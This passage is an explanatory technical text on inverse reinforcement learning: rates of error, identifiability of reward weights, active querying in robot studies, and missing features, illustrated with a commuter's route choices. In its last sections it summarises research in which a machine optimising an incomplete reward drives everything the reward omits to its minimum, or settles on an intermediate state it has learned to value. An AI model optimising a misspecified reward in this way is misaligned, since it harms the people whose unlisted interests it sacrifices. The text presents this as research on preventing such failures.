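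With n demonstrations, the squared error of the weights falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n, as in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The gap in fit between the learned distribution of paths and the best one available, using a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also falls as 1/n. Earlier proofs for IRL gave only the slower rate of 1/√n for a comparable loss. When transitions are deterministic and the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, no method can make the squared error of the weights fall faster than 1/n.

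For the commute, standard formulas for this kind of model give the following errors when the driver's true shares are 20%, 70% and 10%.

| Mornings observed | Cost of a minute | Cost of a turn | Price of a turn in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.18 ± 0.18 | 1.60 ± 0.23 | 1.35 ± 0.07 |
| 400 | 1.18 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.35 ± 0.04 |

The price of a turn is more certain than either weight, because samples that overstate one weight usually overstate the other as well.

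The result holds only if there are enough demonstrations and the behaviour determines every weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour check the second condition with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The proof measures error on a scale based on this matrix, so a weight that barely affects behaviour can still be far off. If no weights reproduce the agent's behaviour, the guarantee still holds, but the fitted weights approach the best available weights instead of true ones.

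Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the min-max method gives the same answer as maximising the probability of the observed actions if data is unlimited or transitions are deterministic. With limited data and random transitions, the answers may differ. For example, a driver on the unpredictable road might have bad luck and need 16 minutes on seven mornings out of ten. The min-max method matches the observed average of 14.2 minutes, which includes the bad luck, whereas the likelihood depends only on which road the driver chose.

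Ignoring luck makes better use of the data in principle, but it can make the weights harder to fit. When transitions are random, the likelihood can have several separate peaks, so a learner may get stuck on a poor one. The min-max loss doesn't have this problem. The paper's results are purely theoretical, and whether any practical algorithm combines both advantages is an open question.

### Classification followed by regression

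*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids alternating between searching for the reward and solving the MDP. It starts from one reward that fits the behaviour and is available immediately, the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action. With this reward, V is log 1 = 0 in every state, Q equals the reward, and the resulting policy is exactly the agent's. Any program that predicts the agent's actions, such as an ordinary classifier, therefore supplies a reward that reproduces its own predictions.

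This reward is a poor guide to what the agent wants in the long run, because it mixes the immediate appeal of an action with the value of its consequences. To separate them, the observer has to fix part of the reward in advance, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state or by specifying the average reward over all actions. The method then estimates long-run values with a series of regressions, each using the previous one's predictions for the next state. A simple formula turns the final values into the reward for each state and action.

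The commute ends after one choice, so the method needs no regressions here. The logarithms of the three shares are −1.61, −0.36 and −2.30. Setting the reward for B to zero gives −1.25 for A and −1.95 for C, and the fitted penalties of 1.18 per minute and 1.60 per turn give the same differences. The method recovers only the rewards, but an observer can then fit the features to them to get weights.

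In simulations, the paper compares its method with DeepPQR, an earlier approach that learns long-run values only from moments when the agent took one particular reference action. With 200 demonstrations and a rare reference action, the new method's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for the new method and 0.70 for DeepPQR. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5.

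The method is weakest for actions that the agent almost never takes. If the classifier estimates an action's probability as 0.1% when it is really 1%, the logarithm is off by 2.3. In the commute example, that error is as large as the effect of two extra minutes of driving. The regressions then carry the error into the estimated values of other states.

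## When does behaviour determine the weights?

The fitted penalties of 1.18 per minute and 1.60 per turn reproduce the driver's choices exactly, and data from more mornings would narrow their margins of error. But some weights stay uncertain no matter how many mornings the observer records. A weight is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it, given the model's assumptions. Identifiability depends mostly on the features and the agent's options, so the observer can often check it before recording any choices.

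### Five sources of ambiguity

| Source | Example | Does a noisily rational model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | With both weights at zero, all three routes tie, so any choice is optimal | Yes |
| Scale | Doubling both weights leaves the ranking of routes unchanged | Only if the observer assumes a noise level |
| Shaping | A penalty for reaching a junction and an equal bonus for leaving it | No |
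| A feature that never differs | Parking at work, at the end of every route | No |
| Features that move together | Minutes driven and fuel burned, in a car that burns fuel at a steady rate | No |

The driver's mistakes rule out the zero reward, because a driver with no preferences would take each route on a third of mornings, not 20%, 70% and 10%. The mistakes also determine the scale of the weights, but only if the observer assumes a particular noise level λ. At the same noise level, a driver with doubled weights would take B on 91% of mornings. The probability of a route is proportional to exp(w·f/λ), where f is the list of the route's feature totals, so only the ratio of w to λ affects the probabilities. Penalties of 1.18 per minute and 1.60 per turn with λ = 1 predict the same shares as penalties of 2.36 and 3.20 with λ = 2, and in both cases a turn is as bad as 1.35 minutes.

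Setting λ to 1 is a convention. In Kang's comparison of the economic and entropy models, it means that the unrecorded influences follow a Gumbel distribution of scale 1, or that a unit of entropy is worth a unit of reward. That distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a penalty of 1.18 per minute means that an extra minute matters slightly less than a typical variation in the unrecorded influences. If a second driver's weights are twice as large, behaviour on these routes cannot show whether that driver cares twice as much about minutes and turns or half as much about everything else.

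### Rewards that cancel along every path

Suppose a small road network has a start, a goal and one junction. A direct road from the start to the goal takes 3 minutes. The road from the start to the junction takes 1 minute, and so does each of the two roads from the junction to the goal. The driver loses 1 unit of reward per minute. Suppose we then lower the reward for the road to the junction by 3 and raise the reward for each road out of it by 3.

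| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | −3 | −3 |
| Start to junction | −1 | −4 |
| Junction to goal, either road | −1 | +2 |
| Whole trip through the junction | −2 | −2 |

A noisily rational driver goes through the junction on 84% of trips under either reward, so no number of trips on this network can show which reward is right. But the two rewards can lead to different behaviour if the network changes. Suppose builders reroute the road to the junction so that it runs straight to the goal, still in 1 minute. The driver would take it on 88% of trips under the original reward and 27% under the altered one.

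This kind of alteration, called potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Υ(s) to each state s and adds γΥ(next state) − Υ(current state) to the reward for each step. Along a path, the agent gains each state's number on arrival and loses it on departure. If the goal's number is zero, only the starting state's number is left, and the agent can't change where it starts. In the example, Υ is −3 at the junction and zero elsewhere.

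Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP. This result does not help the observer in the example, because the term that shaping adds depends on reaching a state, so a penalty for reaching the junction disappears when the road no longer goes there. The altered reward attaches the same penalty to the road itself, so the penalty remains after the builders reroute the road.

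Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains when the observer knows a noisily rational agent's policy, the noise level, the discount factor and the transitions. The rewards that produce the policy π are those of the form

```
R(s, a)  =  λ log π(a|s)  +  v(s)  −  γ E[ v(next state) ]
```

Here v can be any function of the state. Each v gives exactly one reward, and v is the value function under that reward. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns free. In the small network, the driver chooses between two roads at the start and two at the junction. There are four unknown rewards and two independent observed probabilities,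 so two unknowns remain free.

### What a short list of features rules out

If the observer assumes that the reward is a single weight times minutes, the ambiguity in the small network disappears. The altered reward gives −4 to one road that takes a minute and +2 to another, but a single weight would give both roads the same reward. The only weight that fits is −1.

The observer excluded the altered reward by choosing a feature list that cannot express it; the trips provided no evidence against it. Suppose this driver does hate the road to the junction, perhaps after an accident there, and enjoys the scenery on both roads beyond it. The observer would still fit a penalty of 1 per minute, with a margin of error that shrinks towards zero as trips accumulate, and would predict 88% for the rerouted road instead of the correct 27%.

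Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for noisily rational agents, a change in the weights leaves behaviour the same exactly when the reward it adds is a shaping term, ignoring states and actions that the agent never reaches. Shaping therefore makes the weights of a linear reward ambiguous only if some weighted sum of the features is a shaping term. This means that adding features can make identifiable weights unidentifiable. If the observer gives each road in the small network its own feature, behaviour again leaves two numbers undetermined. Pittsburgh taxi models with a separate weight for each road segment have this ambiguity at every junction, because raising the weights of all segments that lead into a junction and lowering those of all segments that lead out by the same amount changes no comparison between routes with the same start and end.

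The rule also covers parking and fuel. A fixed reward for parking at the end of every route is a shaping term, because every route earns it. The observer can also shift weight between fuel and minutes so that the added reward is zero everywhere. But a feature that is the same at every step may still be identifiable. For example, a feature that counts 1 for each road segment has a higher total on routes with more segments, so the taxi data could show that an extra segment was as bad as 1.4 extra seconds of driving.

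### Testing a direction with the curvature of the loss

The curvature of the fitting loss provides a simple numerical test of whether behaviour determines the weights. This loss is the average negative log-probability of the observed routes, and its slope is the expected features minus the observed ones. If the loss curves upwards as the weights move in some direction, it has a single lowest point along that line, which the data can be used to identify. If the loss is flat, all weights along the line fit equally well. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction.

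For the commute the Hessian is easy to calculate. The observed features don't depend on the weights, so only the expected features contribute:

```
H  =  derivative of Σ P(i) f(i) with respect to w
   =  Σ P(i) (f(i) − f̄)(f(i) − f̄)ᵀ        where f̄ = Σ P(i) f(i)
   =  covariance matrix of the feature totals

curvature along a direction d  =  dᵀHd  =  variance of d·f
```

This holds when transitions are deterministic and the noise level is 1. A direction in weight space is a list of changes to the weights. It is identifiable if the sum of the features, each multiplied by the change in its weight, varies among the routes. The variances below use the fitted shares of 20%, 70% and 10%.

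| Change in the weights | Combination of features | A | B | C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | minutes | 10 | 13 | 16 | 2.61 |
| Turns only | turns | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Both by the same amount | minutes + turns | 14 | 14 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Opposite amounts | minutes − turns | 6 | 12 | 16 | 8.16 |
| Parking only | parking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The covariance of minutes and turns is −1.95, a correlation of −0.94, because the quicker routes have more turns. The squared standard errors are the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix divided by the number of trips, which gives the earlier errors of 0.18 per minute and 0.23 per turn for 100 trips. If the two features had the same variances but no correlation, the errors would be only 0.06 and 0.08.

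The correlation has less effect on the estimate of how many extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid a turn. The loss is flattest when both weights grow in a ratio of 1 to 1.28, which is close to the fitted ratio of 1 to 1.35, so moving in that direction mostly changes how consistent the driver is. The curvature there is 0.12, compared with 4.14 in the steepest direction, where one weight grows as the other shrinks. So 100 trips determine the ratio of the weights much more precisely than their overall scale.

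The likelihood has no curvature in the parking weight, because parking multiplies exp(w·f) by the same factor for every route and the factor cancels when the learner calculates probabilities. A fitting program with a penalty on large weights will return a weight of zero for parking, but the zero comes from the penalty, and the driver may detest the car park. If the driver could also take a bus to work, choices between the car and the bus would contain information about parking.

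Suppose the observer adds fuel as a feature, and the car burns 0.1 litres per minute. Weights of −1.18 per minute and 0 per litre fit the data, but so do weights of −0.18 per minute and −10 per litre. Both sets predict the same choices until the driver buys a car that burns half as much fuel. Each minute of driving then still lowers the reward by 1.18 under the first set, but by only 0.68 under the second.

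Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the flat directions don't depend on the weights. The observer can therefore look for them before fitting anything, for example by setting all weights to zero and treating every route as equally likely. The curvature in the other directions does depend on the weights. It approaches zero for a driver who almost never leaves route B, because this model can only estimate the weights from a driver's mistakes.

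When outcomes are uncertain, the covariance of recorded totals can be misleading. If a driver uses two roads equally often, one that always takes 13 minutes and one that takes 10 or 16 with equal probability, the recorded times have a variance of 4.5. This variance doesn't help determine the weight on minutes, because both roads take 13 minutes on average. The correct Hessian excludes variation due to luck by replacing feature totals with feature advantages, which measure how much an action changes the expected total of each feature.

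### Watching the agent in other environments

The two rewards in the small network predicted different behaviour once builders rerouted a road, so an observer who recorded trips before and after the work could tell the rewards apart. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer knows the behaviour of noisily rational agents in two sufficiently different environments that share a reward, the observer can recover that reward up to an added constant.

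Observing behaviour under a second discount factor can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose another driver has the same reward but counts the second road of a trip at half its value. The −3 and +3 no longer cancel, because the later bonus shrinks to 1.5. The original reward predicts that this driver will go through the junction on 86% of trips, and the altered reward predicts 59%.

The condition for "sufficiently different" is a set of linear equations, one for each state-action pair, with two unknowns per state. It holds if the actions affect the transitions in varied enough ways. Cao and colleagues warn that the condition can hold but be close to failing, in which case small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. They also give conditions under which one environment is enough, for instance in some problems where the reward depends on the state but not on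 the action.

In practice, the hardest assumption to check is that the reward is the same, because two drivers with different discount factors may well have different tastes too. The noise level must also be known, and a driver may make more mistakes in an unfamiliar road network.

Observing the agent in a new environment can make some estimates more precise and others less precise. Suppose the observer records 50 ordinary mornings and 50 with the roadworks that add 2 minutes to route B, instead of 100 ordinary mornings. The standard error for how many extra minutes the agent would accept to avoid a turn falls from 0.07 to 0.05 minutes. But the standard errors of the separate weights rise, from 0.18 to 0.20 per minute and from 0.23 to 0.30 per turn. During the roadworks, the three routes lie almost on a straight line when plotted by minutes and turns, which makes the effects of the two features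 even harder to separate.

### Choosing what to observe

A learner that can set the tasks can learn much faster. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that watches one person perform many tasks. The reward in each task has a part that the learner knows and a personal part that never changes. When a driver parks, for example, the known part is getting into the space and the personal part is the driver's standard of courtesy towards other drivers. The person always acts optimally, so the learner cannot learn from the person's mistakes.

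Payments show how the known part helps. Suppose a minute costs the driver €0.20 and a turn €0.40, so the total costs of A, B and C are €3.60, €3.00 and €3.20. A researcher who doesn't know this offers money for taking A, and finds that the driver switches from B when the payment passes €0.60. For C, the driver switches at €0.20. These two amounts determine both weights, in euros:

```
3 × (turn − minute) = 0.60
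3 × minute − turn   = 0.20      so   turn = 0.40,  minute = 0.20
```

Without payments, the choice of B showed only that a turn was as bad as 1 to 3 minutes. The known payments also fix the scale, which observing an optimal driver's ordinary driving could never do. If the researcher is sure that a switching point lies below €1.60, five offers will locate it to within 5 cents, because each offer halves the range.

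Amin and colleagues run this search for all states at once. Their learner builds an environment where the person can either stay in the current state forever or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. Each demonstration shows, for every state, whether its personal reward is above or below a chosen threshold. The number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy and doesn't depend on the number of states. The demonstrations can't determine a constant added to every state's reward, but Amin and colleagues prove that this constant makes no difference in any task of this kind.

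Observers can rarely control a person's world so completely, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks chosen by somebody else, even an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible, and uses the weights at its centre to choose each policy. After each mistake, it rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of the centre and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

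With d features, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes. For ε = 0.1 on the paper's normalised scale, that is 48 mistakes with two features and about 1,065 with ten. In the worst case, any method must make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε). The upper bound does not guarantee that the learner will identify the weights. If the same task comes up every day, the learner copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes, but it learns nothing more about what the person wants.

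### Preferring simple explanations

When no further data is available, the observer can make an assumption about the reward. A common one is sparsity, meaning that most weights or rewards are zero. Ng and Russell's penalty on the absolute size of rewards favours sparse solutions. Such a penalty gives a single answer in the fuel example, but the answer again depends on the units. It puts all the weight on minutes if the observer measures fuel in litres, and all of it on fuel if the observer uses millilitres.

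Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply sparsity to changes in the reward over time instead. Their agent's reward may differ at every step, so each step adds a new set of unknowns. They look for the reward that changes the fewest times while reproducing the agent's policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step. It finds the longest stretch over which one fixed reward can reproduce the policy, starts a new stretch where that fails, and continues to the beginning. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes.

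The algorithm was tested on a grid of 25 cells over 50 time steps, with rewards that changed five times. The table gives averages over ten random reward functions. The agreement score compares the recovered stretches with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random guessing.

| Demonstrations | Changes found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
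| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact policy known | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The assumption works well when the observer knows the policy exactly, but it is impractical for most recordings of people because it needs eight million demonstrations of a 25-cell grid. With less data, the method explains the behaviour with fewer changes than really happened. That explanation is a reasonable cautious summary, but it is not evidence that the agent's goals were stable.

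Shehab and colleagues also assume that a few unknown features can account for the reward at every step. In a test with two true features, the recovered reward transferred well to grids with new obstacles. The features and weights were still not unique, because any two independent mixtures of the true features work equally well. Shehab and colleagues therefore had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing their results with the truth.

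### Indifference and inattention

So far the noise level has been the same for every feature. People who demonstrate a task may attend to some things more than others, and this creates another ambiguity. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot later keeps the cup upright but passes too close to the laptop. They model this with a separate attention level βᵢ for each feature:

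```
P(path)  ∝  exp( Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(path) )
```

The choice probabilities depend on attention (β) and weight (w) only through their product. If the product is zero for distance to the laptop, the person may not care about the laptop (w = 0), or may care but not have attended to it (β = 0). Both cases give the same probabilities, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them. This is the scale problem again, except that each feature now has its own unknown scale, so even the ratios between weights are uncertain. A driver with a penalty of 1.60 per turn and full attention makes the same choices as one with a penalty of 3.20 who attends to turns half as much.

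The observer needs information from outside the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues get it by asking, and they use the demonstrations to decide what to ask about:

1. The learner calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the person controlled carefully should vary little.
2. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, because a variance that is high for one feature may be normal for another.
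3. It picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variances. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.
4. The robot names the neglected features, for example by saying that it is uncertain about distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take them into account.
5. The learner fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations. It assumes low attention to the neglected features in the original ones, and high attention to them in the new ones.

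A feature can have low variance even when the demonstrator ignores it. If the commuter ignored turns but still disliked minutes as much as before, they would take route A on 97% of mornings. The variance of turns would then be 0.26, far lower than the 1.65 for the driver who minds them. The simulated demonstrators can partly correct for this, but the method treats the variances of different features as independent, and Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated.

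### Asking for better demonstrations

In simulation, four features mattered for the robot arm: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup was. The learner received ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five that addressed the features it asked about. Asking about the detected features generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones, though the advantage varied between pairs of features. When the demonstrator had neglected height, the learned reward was already good at the start, because motions that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. The simulated demonstrators followed the formula the learner assumed, so the test conditions were favourable.

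Twelve people then taught a real Franka robot arm to carry a mug. Each gave demonstrations in three conditions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations without giving guidance, first showed the motion it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the motions that the learned reward selected, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best motions. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot first showed its motion.

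These results reflect differences in fitting as well as in the robot's requests. The learner gave extra weight to the named feature only in the condition where the robot had named it. Without that adjustment, the same demonstrations lowered quality by 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from knowing what people were attending to, and less from better demonstrations. The demonstrations did change somewhat, as people who heard the feature's name controlled the other features less tightly, and most reported concentrating on the named one.

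The study did not test whether the method can tell indifference from inattention. The researchers told participants about all four goals so that nobody would be indifferent, and the robot always named the correct feature. The full method uses a language model to pick out features that might not matter, based on what a typical person would want, so it could still misread someone with unusual tastes. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask people whether a feature matters to them before requesting demonstrations.

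### Asking for comparisons

A person who neglected a feature in earlier demonstrations may find it difficult to demonstrate later for the same reason. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows the person two motions and asks which they prefer. The learner keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations about the well-controlled features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of motions whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. The two motions tend to differ in the neglected features, because nearly all the uncertainty is about those.

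The simulations covered two scenes and 20 combinations of neglected features. The standard method started from everything the demonstrations seemed to show, including the misleading parts. The new method's learned rewards scored on average 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where a robot carried a utensil past a stove and a person. If the learner wrongly classed a well-controlled feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

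Twelve people then answered ten questions about simulated motions of the coffee-carrying arm for each of two tasks. The new starting point and naming the neglected feature each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. The researchers gave the learner the true list of neglected features, so these results also exclude errors in detecting them. Comparisons were less physically demanding than demonstrations, with an average rating of 3.8, against 31.7 in the earlier robot study. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant, and the two studies used different people.

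Naming the feature had a drawback in the simulations. With one neglected feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated person compared the motions only on the named feature, so the answers showed which direction was better but not how much that feature mattered relative to the others. For example, a commuter who considers only turns will always prefer one turn to four, no matter how many minutes a turn is worth. As these answers accumulated, the learner gave the named feature more and more weight at the expense of the rest. One participant in the user study also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the other factors.

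## What happens when a feature is missing or the agent is modelled wrongly?

A robot can ask about a neglected feature only if somebody has listed it. When an agent cares about something nobody listed, the learner attributes the effect to the listed features.

Suppose the driver's true penalties are 1 per minute, 0.5 per turn and 4 for passing a school, and the only school is on route A.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Schools | True cost |
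|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| B | 13 | 1 | 0 | 13.5 |
| C | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The driver takes B, avoiding A because of the school. A also has the most turns, so a learner whose only features are minutes and turns attributes the choice to a dislike of turns. As before, it infers that the driver dislikes a turn as much as 1 to 3 extra minutes of driving, but the true figure is half a minute.

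The mistake leads to a wrong prediction when the driver moves to a new town. One route there takes 10 minutes with 4 turns, another takes 13 minutes with 1 turn, and neither passes a school. The learner treats each turn as equivalent to more than a minute of driving, so it predicts that the driver will take the second route. The driver actually takes the first, because at half a minute per turn it is equivalent to 12 minutes and the second to 13.5.

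Observing more mornings in the old town would not correct this. A noisily rational driver with these costs takes B on 86% of mornings and A and C on 7% each. Penalties of 1.67 per minute and 2.5 per turn reproduce those shares exactly, so the learner infers that a turn is as bad as 1.5 minutes. It then predicts that the driver will take the second route in the new town on 92% of trips, when the true figure is 18%.

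### How much can a learner lose by matching the wrong features?

The prospects are better for a learner that only has to do as well as the agent in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng note that their method, which matches the agent's feature expectations, still performs reasonably well if the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features. They state that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward, without giving the constant, which is easy to derive.

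Write the true reward as w·φ(s) + r(s), where w has length 1 at most and the leftover r(s) is never larger than e in size. Suppose the learner matches the agent's feature expectations to within ε. Then

```
V(agent) − V(learner)
   =  w·(μ_agent − μ_learner)  +  E_agent[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]  −  E_learner[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]
   ≤  ε                        +  e/(1−γ)                +  e/(1−γ)
   =  ε + 2e/(1−γ)
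```

The part of the reward that the features miss contributes at most e at each step, and the discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). The effect doubles when comparing two policies, because the missed part can raise one policy's value and lower the other's. With γ = 0.99, the factor on e is therefore 200, so missing 0.01 per step could mean a loss of up to 2 in value. That is small compared with 200, the most that two policies' values can differ if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

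The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose roadworks close route B, and the driver can instead use route D, which takes 13 minutes, has 2 turns and passes no school. D costs 14, so the driver takes it. A learner that chooses between A and C by coin toss also averages 13 minutes and 2 turns, but it passes the school on half its trips. Its average cost is 16, which is 2 more than the driver's, even though it matches both listed features exactly. Weights on minutes and turns alone can't reduce the largest error in the costs of A, C and D below 1, which they achieve by giving each route a cost of 15. With a single decision and no discounting, 1/(1−γ) becomes 1, and the bound is 2e = 2.

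The bound holds only where the learner has matched the agent's features. In the new town, the learner has weights but no demonstrations to match. The town has no school, so the leftover is zero, and the learner's whole loss of 1.5 from taking the second route comes from the first term in the derivation. The driver's totals are 10 minutes and 4 turns, the learner's are 13 minutes and 1 turn, and nothing in the method keeps them close.

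### A learner that sees less than its teacher

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure how much harm an incomplete list of features can do. They assume the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the teacher's features, and the learner sees only some of those features or some weighted combinations of them. Their measure, the teaching risk, is the most the reward can change when the feature vector moves a distance of 1 without altering anything the learner sees.

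If the learner sees only some of the features, the teaching risk is the length of the missing part of the weight vector, after the whole vector is scaled to length 1. For the driver who avoids schools, the risk is 0.96 if the feature list leaves out the school and 0.12 if it leaves out turns. Like other comparisons of weights, these numbers depend on the features' units.

Haug and colleagues prove that if a learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features it sees, its loss is at most the teaching risk times the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. This bound is often pessimistic. In the example with route D, it is about 29 on the driver's cost scale, while the coin-tossing learner loses 2. In their experiments on grid worlds with 100 features, learners' performance varied less when the teaching risk was low, but many learners did well even when it was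 fairly high.

A teacher who knows what the learner cannot see may do better by demonstrating something other than the best behaviour. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells whose rewards rise evenly from negative at the left end to positive at the right. The learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. A learner can go left instead, stay in the two worst cells, and still visit the middle cell as often as this policy does. If the teacher moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the worst a learner can do while matching the demonstration is to move between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, which is a much smaller mistake.

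An observer may not notice an omission that matters. One of their results is that if the teaching risk is above zero, the agent's best policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. But the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, like a ball. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the set has corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many different weights. Route B is at such a corner, so it still looks optimal after the observer leaves out the school.

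Calculating the teaching risk also requires the agent's true weights, so an observer who does not know them cannot do it. A teacher can use the teaching risk to decide which feature to explain next, and in the experiments this worked consistently better than explaining features chosen at random.

### Optimising an incomplete reward

A missing feature is more dangerous when a machine optimises the fitted reward instead of staying close to what the agent did. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a machine whose reward covers only some of the things a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each thing, but resources are limited. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, everything the reward omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted thing a little further and use the freed resources to increase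 its reward.

That minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, whichever things the reward covers. The machine has to keep optimising a fixed reward towards its highest possible value, and two further conditions have to hold:

- Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person. This is the case, for example, if each thing brings smaller and smaller benefits as it increases, while its cost in resources does not shrink.
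- At least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In a simulation that starts with high diversity and well-being, the total rises at first, then levels off and falls.

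In this calculation the floor at zero limits the damage. Abbeel and Ng's setting has a similar limit, because the omitted part of the reward is at most e per step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case requires an omitted quantity that can fall almost without limit, so their result is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's.

An error that is small compared with the largest reward can still ruin a policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states. The agent passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, M. Each visit to the goal is followed by a very long wait in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is M/20 instead of −1, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step. The error is only about 5% of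 M, but it exceeds the average reward per step from pursuing the goal because visits to the goal are so rare.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted feature exactly as it was. Any gain in its reward is then a gain for the person, but the machine has to protect things nobody has listed. The second is for the person to revise the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first revision, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Revision does guarantee an improvement if the machine never wastes resources, changes the world slowly, and always has a reward that includes the features that would currently benefit the person most per unit of resources.

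### Noticing that no weights fit

A poor fit can reveal a missing feature, but only if the observer has more behaviour to explain than weights to adjust. Suppose the driver who avoids schools can use all four routes, and takes B on 56% of mornings, D on 34%, and A and C on 5% each. In minutes and turns, D is exactly halfway between A and C, so a model with only those features cannot make D more likely than both of them. The best fit gives A, C and D about 15% each. After a hundred mornings, the observer would see that these predictions don't match the driver's choices.

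In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) write the cost weights of a noisily rational person as a unit vector θ multiplied by a confidence β, and infer both. If some θ explains the person's behaviour well, that θ gets a high probability together with a high β. If none does, the behaviour looks almost random under every θ, so β is low for all of them. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

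In their first study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. The researchers told the participants what to prioritise.

| Instruction | Listed feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights |
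| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, with a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence that people wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration was unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The school and the turns on route A cause the same problem. With routes A, B and C, the fitted weights have a length of 3.0, compared with 1.1 for the driver's true weights on minutes and turns, so leaving out the school makes the observer more confident. Adding route D reduces the length to 1.6.

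The fourth case is a false alarm. The feature summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path dropped to the table immediately. People lowered the cup gradually, and the robot treated this as a mistake.

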